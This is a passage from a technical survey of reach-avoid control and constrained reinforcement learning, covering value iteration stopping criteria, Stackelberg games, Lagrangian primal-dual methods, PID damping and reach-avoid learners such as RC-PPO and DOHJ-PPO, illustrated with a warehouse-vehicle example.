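The upper estimates converge only if the solution is unique, so the method first merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that leave it. In the three-state example, this removes the option to stay. The equation becomes V = 0.9V + 0.08, whose only solution is 0.8. The gap between the estimates shrinks by a tenth with each update and falls below 0.01 after 44 updates.

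Removing the option to stay is harmless when the only goal is to reach the target. Under a risk limit of 0.16, however, the best policy has to stay forever in one run in five. Without that option, every policy has a risk of 0.2, so the problem appears to have no solution. A designer with a risk limit therefore cannot remove the option before solving the constrained problem.

Merging can also fail with an opponent. Suppose the opponent controls a junction and can send the vehicle to bay 1, where leaving succeeds with probability 0.6, or to bay 2, where it succeeds with probability 0.9. The vehicle can return to the junction from either bay. Bay 2 is worth 0.9, but the junction is worth only 0.6 because the opponent will always choose bay 1. Merging all three would wrongly give the junction a value of 0.9.

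Kelmendi and colleagues keep the states separate and lower the upper estimates instead, a step they call deflating. They use the current lower estimates to find the moves the opponent would avoid. In each end component that remains without those moves, they reduce the upper estimates to that of the vehicle's best exit. In most of their tests on games, adding the guarantee took almost no extra time. In the largest version of a cloud-computing model, which had more than 17,000 components to deflate, the running time rose from 6 to 59 seconds. A version that updated only the states visited in simulations took 4 seconds.

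Games with simultaneous moves are harder still. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives the first valid stopping rule, after two earlier attempts were found to be wrong. One difficulty is that the player who wants to reach the target may have no optimal strategy. In a well-known example, a player wants to run home without getting wet, and an opponent has one snowball. If the player runs with a small probability ε in each round, the opponent's best throw hits with probability ε, so the player gets home dry with probability 1 − ε. Reducing ε improves the player's chances, but at ε = 0 the player never runs and so never gets home. The value is therefore 1, although no strategy achieves it.

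### Leaders and followers

The max-min recursion describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, responds. Here the controller is the leader. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2024), in *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, study a discounted version in which the leader's action can also limit what the follower may do. For example, a vehicle that stops in a doorway prevents others from passing through.

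In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best response to the other's. This can give the leader a poor policy when the leader's action limits the follower's options, because the leader treats the follower's action as fixed and ignores that effect. Goktas and colleagues show that the leader's loss in such an equilibrium is never lower than in the Stackelberg solution. In their reach-avoid experiments, Stackelberg policies were safer and better at reaching the target. This advantage depends on the leader's action limiting the follower's options. In the two-aisle example, where it does not, committing first lowers the vehicle's chance of getting through from 0.7 to 0.5.

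### Robust processes with several final sets

Absorbing target and unsafe sets make a reach-avoid problem multichain, which is where Haviv's conflict arises. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) shows that a multichain process with an adversary need not cause that conflict. The opponent sees the state and action, then picks the transition probabilities from a given set, independently in each state. The controller maximises the gain, which in a reach-avoid problem is the probability of reaching the target. Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even against an opponent who uses the full history. The conflict in Haviv's example therefore comes from the shared risk budget, not from the multichain structure alone.

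Their Bellman system has two equations:

g(s) = max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of min over p of [ reward(s, a) + Σ p(s′) h(s′) ]

The second equation allows only the choices that achieve the optimum in the first. The function h, called the bias, measures how much reward the process gains or loses before it settles down.

This system removes the false solutions in the three-state example. Suppose the opponent can choose any β up to 0.2, and the process earns 1 per step in the target. A gain of 0.9 at the start satisfies the first equation only if the process stays, since trying gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.89. But staying turns the second equation into 0.9 + h = h, which is impossible. At a gain of 0.8, staying and trying tie in the first equation, and trying satisfies the second with h = −8 at the start and 0 elsewhere. Staying still fails the second equation,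 so the system gives the right policy as well as the right value.

A finite solution for h does not always exist. Wang and Atia prove that one does when, for example, each of the opponent's sets consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. They also point out that the gain can jump. If the opponent can lower each try's probability of ending the run, but not to zero, the process still leaves the start eventually and the gain remains 0.8. If the opponent can lower it to zero, the gain is 0.

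### A worst-case guarantee or a probability limit?

A positive value in the distance-based formulation guarantees safe arrival in every run, but only if the disturbance stays within its allowed range. A risk budget covers every disturbance in the model, but it allows some accidents and depends on the probabilities being correct.

The worst-case approach also applies to every state the vehicle can enter on the way. If V is positive at the start, the controller can keep it positive until the vehicle arrives. A robot therefore has the same protection in a rarely used corridor as in the main aisle. A limit on average risk does not provide this equal protection.

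This protection is often unavailable. In the warehouse, both slow and fast driving can cause a collision in a single step, so an opponent who chooses among the possible outcomes will crash the vehicle at once, and no policy can guarantee arrival. The designer has to exclude some outcomes, and deciding which ones requires considering their probabilities. Suppose wind gusts are independent and normally distributed, and the designer plans for gusts of up to three standard deviations. A larger gust occurs in only 0.27% of steps, but the chance of at least one in 100 steps is about 24%. Planning for four standard deviations reduces this to about 0.6%, but leaves fewer states from which safe arrival is possible.

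The max-min probability combines the two approaches by assigning probabilities to the noise and making no assumption about how the adversary will behave. If its value from the initial state is at least 1 − w, the corresponding policy also keeps the risk within the budget w, because a run that reaches the target first has avoided the unsafe set. If the value is lower, the budget may still be achievable. In the three-state example, the value is 0.8, but a decision maker can keep the risk within 0.16 by sometimes giving up.

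## How are Lagrangian methods used in safe reinforcement learning?

Value iteration and linear programming require the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't know them, so the algorithm has to estimate a policy's effects from runs in a simulator or the real world. The usual way to add a safety limit is to learn the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), such methods dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms that don't build a model of the environment. They are easy to add to existing software, but they often break the limit during training, and the quantity they limit is usually not the probability of an accident.

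### The primal-dual loop

Papers in this field usually maximise a reward and use the word "cost" for the quantity under the limit. Let J_R be the expected total reward and J_C the expected total safety cost, which must not exceed d. J_C takes the place of the risk W, and d takes the place of the budget w. The Lagrangian is then

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and each round of the loop has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantages of its actions. The reward advantage A_R is the extra reward an action brings compared with the policy's average from the same state, and A_C is the extra safety cost.
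2. Change the policy so that actions with a high A_R − λA_C become more likely.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the step size.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for constraint violation. The second step can use any standard learning algorithm, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy. A large λ makes the combined advantage large, which can destabilise learning, so programs often divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ.

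We can follow the loop in the warehouse, with a risk budget of 0.1 and a step size of 50. Suppose the learner estimates everything perfectly and always finds the lowest-cost policy for the current λ. Driving fast is best when λ is below 12.5, and it exceeds the budget by 0.1, so λ rises by 5 per round, from 0 to 5, 10 and 15. Driving slowly is best above 12.5, and its risk is 0.06 below the budget, so λ then falls by 3. After that, the loop repeats the same eight rounds forever:

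| λ | Best policy | Risk | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Slow | 0.04 | 12 |
| 12 | Fast | 0.20 | 17 |
| 17 | Slow | 0.04 | 14 |
| 14 | Slow | 0.04 | 11 |
| 11 | Fast | 0.20 | 16 |
| 16 | Slow | 0.04 | 13 |
| 13 | Slow | 0.04 | 10 |
| 10 | Fast | 0.20 | 15 |

Three of the eight rounds give policies with twice the permitted risk, and the other five give policies with a cost of 8 when 7.25 is achievable. But the eight policies are optimal as a mixture. If the vehicle picks one at random before each trip, it drives fast with probability 3/8, which gives a risk of exactly 0.1 and a cost of 7.25.

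The vehicle has to pick a policy once and keep it for the whole trip. If it picked again at every step, the risk would be about 0.127, which is over the budget.

A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 12.5, but the best policy still switches between fast and slow.

### Why guarantees concern averages

The update rule explains why the mixture meets the limit. Each round changes λ by η times the excess risk, so after K rounds the average excess is at most

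(final λ − initial λ) / (ηK)

If λ stays bounded, this limit shrinks to zero as K grows, no matter how unsafe some individual policies are. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses this argument to prove that its algorithm reaches the required safety on average over all rounds. The result does not cover the last policy, which is the one a designer would normally deploy.

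Real learners change the policy gradually, but they can oscillate too. Every policy in the warehouse has V + 12.5W = 8.5, so the Lagrangian simplifies to

7.25 + (λ − 12.5)(W − 0.1)

Let x be the excess risk, W − 0.1, and let y be λ − 12.5. The learner changes x to make the product xy smaller, while the multiplier update changes y to make it larger:

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

While the policy is too risky, y rises, and once y is positive it pushes x down. But y peaks when x reaches zero, so the policy overshoots the right level of risk and becomes too cautious. Then y falls, the policy becomes riskier again, and the pair (x, y) circles the solution, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the risk. Each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the circle slowly widens until the pair reaches the limits of the allowed values.

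### Damping the oscillation

Control engineers know this behaviour well. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They add two terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in safety cost)

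The proportional term lowers λ as soon as the excess shrinks, and the derivative term raises λ when the safety cost is rising, even if that cost is still within the limit.

Another remedy, called optimism, updates each variable using a forecast of the other, which is twice the other's current value minus its previous one. The table shows the distance from the solution under the plain update and both remedies, starting from x = 1 and y = 0 in rescaled units, with η = 0.5 and a proportional gain of 1.

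| Updates | Plain | With a proportional term | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 2.44 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 3.81 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Regularisation adds a term that penalises extreme values, which also damps the cycle but moves the solution. In the warehouse example, subtracting (τ/2)λ² from the Lagrangian makes the learner settle at a risk of 0.1 + 12.5τ. With τ = 0.001 the risk is 0.1125, so the designer must either reduce τ over time or set a tighter limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves that with either optimism or regularisation, the policies can converge, not only their averages.

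### What the zero-gap theorems promise

The loop maximises the Lagrangian, so it can find the constrained optimum only if there is no duality gap. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove that discounted problems with continuous states and actions have no duality gap if rewards are bounded, some policy is strictly feasible, and the learner can use any randomised policy.

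A neural network can represent only some policies. Suppose that for every policy, the network can match the action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. Paternain and colleagues prove that the best bound from the multipliers is then lower than the true optimum by at most

(B + λ′) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor and λ′ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. They conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network. But the price depends on the multiplier as well as on ε. The total discounted reward is at most B/(1 − γ), so the possible loss is a fraction ε(1 + λ′/B) of that maximum. With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and λ′ = 9, this is 10%. Approximation errors are therefore more expensive when the safety limit is hard to meet.

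For some common policy classes, ε is not small. In continuous control, many learners choose one preferred action in each state and add Gaussian noise. A robot with such a policy cannot pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, because the average of the two directions leads into the obstacle.

The convergence proof also assumes that for every λ, the learner finds a policy within a fixed distance of the best one. Paternain and colleagues consider this reasonable because such algorithms perform well in practice, but a designer who trains a deep network cannot check whether the assumption holds. Even with the right multiplier, the learner can end up with a policy that breaks the limit when policies tie, as in the two-branch example with a budget of 0.14.

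### Giving the multiplier to the policy

One way to deal with ties is to keep updating λ after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds λ to the policy's input, so the policy learns what to do in each state for a range of multipliers. During operation, λ keeps changing in response to the safety costs the system incurs, and the policy's actions change with it. The system therefore switches between policies that would each be unsuitable alone, and this switching produces the right mixture of them.

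Suppose a fleet of warehouse vehicles shares one multiplier, λ. A collision raises it by 0.9η and a safe trip lowers it by 0.1η. As long as λ stays bounded, at most 10% of trips end in a collision in the long run. The multiplier reflects the outcomes of earlier trips, much as a remaining risk budget does.

But this limit applies across many trips. Within one reach-avoid run, it has the same weakness as subtracting past accidents from the budget, because λ would fall on the way from i to j, making the vehicle more likely to choose b.

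*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the multiplier between episodes at deployment. The update needs an upper bound on λ, which the researchers set separately for each environment. They tested a range of fixed multipliers and chose the largest one up to which the return stayed above 75% of its value at λ = 0. The bounds ranged from 1 to 30. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its bound, usually within the first three episodes, and then slowly declined. The designer therefore still has to find the multiplier's scale by experiment, but doesn't need to know its exact value in advance.

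### A discounted cost is not a probability

Most of these algorithms discount future safety costs the way they discount future rewards. Suppose a crash has a safety cost of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37 and a crash at step 300 as 0.05. A policy that is certain to crash at step 300 satisfies a limit of 0.05, so the learner can meet the limit by delaying crashes instead of preventing them. This matters little on the short warehouse trips, where fast driving counts as 0.196 instead of 0.20, but many robot tasks last for hundreds of steps.

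Paternain and colleagues calculate that the probability of any unsafe step up to time T stays below δ if the discounted sum of each step's probability of being unsafe is below δγᵀ. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.018 for 100 steps and 0.0003 for 500. No positive limit on this sum guarantees safety forever.

For runs of fixed length, the designer can drop the discount and limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. By Boole's inequality, this also keeps the probability of an unsafe run within δ, but it can be much too cautious if the system stays unsafe after an accident. With δ = 0.05 and an average of 50 unsafe steps per accident, the limit allows an accident probability of only 0.001. Adding a flag to the state to record whether the run has already been unsafe avoids this, because the designer can then count only the first unsafe step.

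### Averages over starting states

Training usually starts each run from a randomly chosen state, and the limit applies to the average risk over these states. Suppose nine trips in ten begin in an empty aisle, with a risk of 0.02, and the tenth begins next to a loading crew, with a risk of 0.8. The average risk is 0.098, which meets a limit of 0.1. The random start plays the same role as state i in the two-branch example, so a single multiplier applies the same penalty to risk everywhere and does not ensure that the risk from any particular starting state meets the limit.

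Setting a limit for every state would require a multiplier for every state. *EigenSafe* (2025), a method for learning how safe each state and action is, acknowledges that its multiplier should in theory vary with both, but in practice it uses a single number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. A single large multiplier can do this, but it also applies in states where a much smaller one would be enough.

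### When the learner cannot feel the limit

Absorbing sets cause a further difficulty. Lee and Ryu note that in a multichain process, the long-run average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly. They prove that this reward changes continuously as long as the policy gives every action a positive probability, as most neural-network policies do.

The three-state example shows why this does not help with a risk limit. The limit is 0.16, and every stationary policy that ever tries has a risk of 0.2. The risk is constant, and therefore continuous, over these policies, so the learner has no gradient to follow. The excess risk is 0.04 in every round, so λ rises forever without changing the policy.

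Discounting hides the problem. Only one try in ten ends the run, so a policy that tries with probability 0.4 has a 0.04 chance of ending the run at each step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted risk is 0.2 × 0.0396/0.0496, or just under 0.16, so it appears to meet the limit. Its true risk is still 0.2, because the policy delays the accident without making it less likely.

Lee and Ryu's learning method keeps the probability of every action above a fixed minimum, and they prove that it comes close to the best policy that gives every action a positive probability. The problem they study has no safety limit. In the three-state example with the limit, no policy that gives every action a positive probability is feasible.

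### Learning from the probability itself

Chen and colleagues instead constrain the probability that the whole run is safe. To do this, a learner has to know how a change in the policy affects that probability. They show that its gradient is the expected value of

G × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t, and G is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise. After a safe run, the learner makes all the actions in that run more likely. After an unsafe run, it changes nothing. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of 1 at the end of every safe run, so the method fits into standard software.

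Learning only from safe runs is slow when few runs are safe. A second version replaces G with an indicator, which is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise, multiplied by an estimate of the probability that the run will stay safe. The learner can then also use the safe part of a run that later fails. In a simulated navigation task, this version converged faster and varied less between runs.

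In the paper's comparison, the best reward under this probability constraint is at least as high as under the cautious limit on the number of unsafe steps, for the same guaranteed safety. For long runs, it is higher by at most about λδ, where λ is the optimal multiplier for the cautious limit. The same quantity bounds the duality gap. Schmid and colleagues could rule out a gap because their policies can use a safety flag and a random choice made at the start, whereas this paper's policies depend only on the current state.

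In one test, a simulated lunar lander had to stay below a speed limit for the whole descent with probability 0.95. It did so in 84.3% of runs without a constraint, 89.0% with a standard Lagrangian limit on accumulated cost, and 93.3% and 95.3% with the two versions of the new method.

| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: safety | Car robot: return | Car robot: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
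| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Limit on accumulated cost | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Limit on probability | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

The methods in the first two rows use a learning algorithm called DDPG and the third uses the new gradient, so the change of constraint may explain only part of the difference. For the point robot, the difference in return is also small compared with the variation, which was about 6 for both constrained methods.

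### How much data does a strict limit need?

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) gives the first near-optimal bounds on the data needed to learn under a limit on a long-run average. The learner can use a simulator to sample the next state for any state and action, so it does not need to explore. It estimates the transition probabilities and then runs the primal-dual loop on the estimated model.

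If the policy may miss both the best reward and the limit by up to ε, the number of samples needed is roughly

S × A × (B + H) / ε²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. B is the longest average time that any deterministic policy spends in transient states, and H is the largest difference in bias between two states. If the policy has to meet the limit exactly, the number is larger by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. Wei and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this factor.

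Their results cover multichain processes, so they apply to reach-avoid problems with absorbing sets. In the warehouse, the safest policy avoids a collision with probability 0.96 and the requirement is 0.90, which leaves a margin of 0.06. With that margin, guaranteeing that a policy fully meets the requirement could take about 278 times as much data as guaranteeing that it approximately does. In Haviv's example the margin is zero, so no amount of data is enough to guarantee that the requirement is fully met.

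The learner outputs a mixture of all the policies from the loop. As in the warehouse, the decision maker has to pick one at the start and keep it. The method also needs much more computation than the data requirement suggests, because halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 4 but the paper's bound on the number of planning rounds by 256.

### Why results are sensitive to λ

*Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the initial value of λ and its learning rate. If either is too large, the reward may be low, and if either is too small, the policy may exceed the limit.

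In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity in 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. The tasks came from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a standard benchmark whose paper described the Lagrangian method as dependable but limited. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The multiplier that brought the average safety cost to the limit differed widely between tasks and also depended on the limit. Results varied so much between repeated runs that a method could meet the limit on average while some runs broke it. In one task, a fixed multiplier chosen to give a safety cost of 25 gave 4.75.

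Some of this sensitivity follows from theory. At an optimum, λ equals the slope of the trade-off curve between reward and safety cost. Where the curve is nearly straight, many points have almost the same slope, so a small change in λ can change the policy substantially. In the warehouse, an extreme case, raising λ from 12 to 13 reduces the risk from 0.20 to 0.04.

Updating λ during training removes the need to choose a fixed value. In tests on four of the tasks, automatic updates matched the best fixed multiplier on two and did better on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the different path that learning takes when λ changes. In these tests λ started close to zero, so the learner may have been able to master the task before the penalty for unsafe behavior became large.

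Neither plain nor PID updates were consistently better, and the best method for a task sometimes changed with the limit. But Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, which had no derivative term and used gains of 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the plain update. The comparison is therefore partly between slow and fast multiplier updates. Their advice to test every method at several limits seems sound, because a result at one limit is weak evidence about another.

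### A controller with a moving limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce oscillation further with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which differs from a PID update in two ways. The target starts at the policy's current safety cost and moves smoothly down to the real limit, so λ does not jump at the start of training. The controller also estimates how much of the change in safety cost comes from noise and from changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to compensate.

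Zhang and colleagues measured how often the policy broke the limit during training, for four learning algorithms and two tasks:

| Algorithm | CarPush: plain | CarPush: PID | CarPush: new | RacecarGoal: plain | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
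| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The new controller did best every time, but on RacecarGoal it made little difference to DDPG and TD3. Even the best combination broke the limit 29% of the time, which rules out training on a real vehicle among people. The final policies were safer. On a swimming task, their violation rates were 14% and 12% with the new controller, compared with 28% and 38% with PID.

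The paper's headline claim is that its method reduces violations by up to 74%. That figure matches the best setting in a test of one of the controller's gains, where the violation rate with PPO on RacecarGoal was 20%, compared with 79% under PID. With a gain 100 times larger, the rate was 70%, a reduction of only 12%. All the settings beat PID, as Zhang and colleagues say, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on tuning.

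A method with a lower average safety cost can still have worse accidents. In a car-navigation test, *Saute RL* (2022) reported a mean safety cost of 13.7 with PID updates and 16.7 with a plain Lagrangian method, but the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded was 83 with PID and 64 with the plain method. The paper's method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, had a mean cost of 0.22 and almost the same task performance.

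### Language models under a harm limit

Developers can use the same loop to fine-tune a language model. The prompt is the starting state, and the response is the run. One model scores the response for helpfulness, and another scores it for harm. The learner maximises average helpfulness minus λ times average harm, and λ rises whenever average harm exceeds the limit. Because each response ends, developers can score it as a whole and do not need to discount.

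Averaging over starting states is still a problem. Suppose one prompt in 200 asks for dangerous help, and the limit allows 1% of responses to be harmful. A model that complies with every dangerous request is harmful only 0.5% of the time and meets the limit. If the harm score can be negative, very mild answers to ordinary questions can also offset dangerous ones. Developers could set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each category of prompt, but they would then need enough examples of the rare categories to estimate the harm in each.

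## Do learning methods designed for reach-avoid tasks do better?

In published tests, they usually do better than Lagrangian methods. The three methods in this section generally reached their targets at least as often, and the two that also minimise cost had lower costs. But most of the Lagrangian learners were solving a different problem, and the researchers did little to tune them.

In the primal-dual loop, reaching the target is usually a reward that the learner weighs against other totals. The methods below instead encode reaching the target and avoiding unsafe states in a Bellman equation built from maxima and minima, like the distance-based equation for games against an adversary.

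### A cost allowance as part of the state

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) studies deterministic systems that must reach a target at the lowest cost without entering an unsafe set. Its method, RC-PPO, adds two variables to the state x. The safety flag y is −1 until the run becomes unsafe and 1 from then on. The cost allowance z starts at z₀ and falls by the cost of each step.

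Let g(x) be zero or negative inside the target and positive outside it, and let C be a positive constant. RC-PPO combines all three requirements in one function:

ĝ(x, y, z) = max{ g(x), Cy, −z }

This is zero or negative only if the vehicle is in the target, has been safe throughout and has not overspent. The reachability value V is the lowest ĝ that the vehicle can achieve at any time during the run, so

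V(x, y, z) = min{ ĝ(x, y, z), min over actions of V(x′, y′, z′) }

where the primes mark the next state. If V is zero or negative, the vehicle can arrive safely at a cost of at most z₀. The smallest z₀ for which this holds is the minimum cost, and bisection can find it because a larger allowance never makes the task harder.

Suppose a vehicle can reach the dock by a clear route at a cost of 8 or through an unsafe walkway at a cost of 6. With z₀ = 7, the clear route ends with z = −1 and the walkway route ends with y = 1, so V is positive. With z₀ = 8, the clear route ends with z = 0, so V is zero.

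The allowance in RC-PPO is a remaining budget for cost rather than risk, and it can be updated by subtracting past costs because the process is deterministic. RC-PPO makes safety a hard requirement, which excludes the problems where the conflict in Haviv's example arises.

During training, So and colleagues draw z₀ at random for each run, so one network learns a policy for every allowance in a chosen range. They then make the policy deterministic, retrain the value function for it and search for the smallest z₀ that works from each state. The designer must supply functions that describe the target and the unsafe set, but the method doesn't require known dynamics. The convergence proof covers a simplified version with finitely many states and guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

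A discount factor makes the update a contraction, but it also makes V too high. So and colleagues prove that V still has the right sign if ĝ is far enough below zero whenever it is negative, which is why they set g to −300 throughout the target. But ĝ also contains −z, which is close to zero whenever the vehicle arrives with little of its allowance left. This happens near the limit the bisection is meant to find, so the method may return a higher limit than necessary.

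### Up to 57% lower costs

The six simulated tasks include swinging up a pendulum, moving a hopping robot past obstacles and flying a quadrotor through a windy city. The Lagrangian baselines maximised a discounted reward for reaching the target. They either set a limit of zero on collisions and a separate limit on cost, or applied fixed penalties to both.

When the reward came only at the target, the baselines rarely reached it. After So and colleagues added a reward for getting closer, several baselines reached the target about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57% lower. On the pendulum, RC-PPO swung back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but used less effort. In the wind, it first flew downwind and arrived sooner, which saved some of the energy needed to stay in the air.

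Another test added noise to the pendulum's controls. The table gives the paper's measure of additional cumulative cost for four methods that reached the target in at least 99% of runs.

| Method | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO (Lagrangian, with an estimate of the risk from each state) | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO with a fixed multiplier of 0.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |
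| CPPO (PID updates), highest cost limit | 212.7 | 299.8 | 298.4 |

RC-PPO's advantage over the next best method falls from 62% without noise to 12% with large noise. The test covers only one task, a pendulum with no unsafe set, so it does not measure safety.

The researchers set the baselines' cost limits to a tenth, a third and the whole of RC-PPO's average cost. If RC-PPO is close to optimal, no policy can reach the target within either of the lower limits, unless discounting loosens them enough. The fixed multipliers were 0.1 and 10. These choices are far from a thorough search, since the best multiplier varied widely between tasks in the study by Spoor and colleagues.

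So and colleagues searched a wider range of reward functions for ordinary PPO, varying the reward for reaching the target, the penalty for each step outside it and the weight on cost. RC-PPO beat every combination. But every combination penalised time, while RC-PPO saved energy on the pendulum by taking longer. Discounting the reward for arriving also favours arriving sooner. The search is good evidence against the reward functions it tested, but none of them ignored arrival time or included a term for unsafe states.

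### Does a weighted sum have to fail?

So and colleagues also give an example in which every weight on cost fails to produce the optimal policy. A run starts at A or B with equal probability. From A, going left reaches a target at a cost of 10, and going right reaches another at a cost of 20. From B, going left reaches a target at a cost of 30, and going right costs nothing but never reaches a target. The best policy that always reaches a target goes left from both A and B, with an average cost of 20.

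The target on A's left has a reward of 10, and each of the others has a reward of 20. If cost has weight w, going left from A is better only if w is above 1, and going left from B is better only if w is below 2/3. No single weight therefore makes going left better from both A and B.

A limit of 20 on average cost fails too. Going right from A and going left from B two thirds of the time meets the limit and earns an average reward of 16.7, compared with 15 for the best policy. (The paper gives 23.3, apparently because it leaves out the probability of starting at B.)

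The difficulty comes from the unequal rewards. If every target has the same value, going left from A is always better, and a penalty of more than 30 for failing to arrive makes going left from B better too. According to So and colleagues, repairing the rewards requires knowing the optimal policy, but when the rewards are equal, the designer only has to make the penalty for failure large enough. A Lagrange multiplier on the probability of failure does this.

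So the example shows that a badly chosen reward can rule out the right policy, but it doesn't show that a Lagrangian method cannot find that policy. A multiplier can still be hard to learn in practice, because a very large penalty can make differences in cost hard to detect.

### Two objectives in one run

A reach-avoid task ends at the target, so an aircraft that flies through its target has succeeded even if it is heading towards a wall. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) studies two harder tasks: reaching a target and staying safe forever, and reaching two targets in either order. Its method does not minimise cost.

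Let r(s) be positive inside the target and q(s) positive where the system is safe. The score of a run in the first task is the smaller of its highest r and its lowest q, so it is positive only if the run reaches the target and always stays safe. The designer cannot solve the two objectives separately and take the smaller value. In one of the paper's examples, a boat drifts downstream towards two islands and can reach either, but the current is too strong to cross between them. The smaller of the two islands' values is positive, even though no policy reaches both.

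Sharpless and colleagues prove that a two-stage calculation gives the right value. The first stage solves an avoid problem to find A(s), the largest safety margin that the system can keep forever from state s. The second solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with r(s) replaced by min{r(s), A(s)}:

V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ min{r(s), A(s)}, max over actions of V(s′) } }

A part of the target from which a crash is unavoidable now has a negative value, so the aircraft gains nothing by flying there.

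The two-target task breaks down into three reach problems. The first two give R₁(s) and R₂(s), the values of reaching each target alone. The third uses the reward

max{ min{r₁(s), R₂(s)}, min{r₂(s), R₁(s)} }

which is positive only where the system is in one target and can still reach the other. For the boat, it is negative on both islands.

The policy needs some memory. Suppose a robot starts at a junction with one target on the left and another on the right. A deterministic policy that depends only on the robot's position makes the same choice at every visit to the junction, so it reaches only one target. The method therefore adds two variables to the state, which are the highest value so far of each reward or, in the first task, the highest r and the lowest q so far. Sharpless and colleagues prove that no further information about the past can improve the result.

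The Bellman equation for V still uses only the original states, because the modified reward already includes the value of the second stage. The policy uses the extra variables to determine which stage the run has reached, much as a lottery policy needs memory to record that it has switched.

These theorems assume finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. The learning algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, and RC-PPO both handle randomness by averaging the right-hand side of the equation. With random dynamics, the sign of the average no longer shows whether the policy is likely to succeed. A policy that finishes with a margin of 10 one time in ten and −1 otherwise has a positive average of 0.1, although it fails 90% of the time. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for random dynamics need more work.

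They tested both tasks in four simulated environments, including a fighter jet and a running robot. Over 1,000 runs each, DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every test, against ten other methods. Most of the baselines could achieve one objective but often failed at both. With random disturbances to the running robot, DOHJ-PPO led the next best method by 8% to 22% in the first task at moderate noise, but all methods did equally badly at the highest noise level. These results come from the best of three training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the training is.

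The Lagrangian baselines again had different objectives. For the two-target task, Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions of constrained PPO. The version most faithful to the task required the lower of the two best rewards to be non-negative, and it did worst. The version that did best required only that the sum of those best rewards be non-negative, so a robot deep inside one target could meet the constraint without reaching the other. Sharpless and colleagues therefore looked for a formulation that suited the baseline, but they report the same settings for its multiplier updates in three of the four environments.

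Part of DOHJ-PPO's advantage comes from how it collects data. It starts the training runs for the simpler problems from states that the main policy has visited. Without this step, it did no better than baselines such as constrained PPO, so the new Bellman equations alone do not explain the results.

### A certificate for the probability of success

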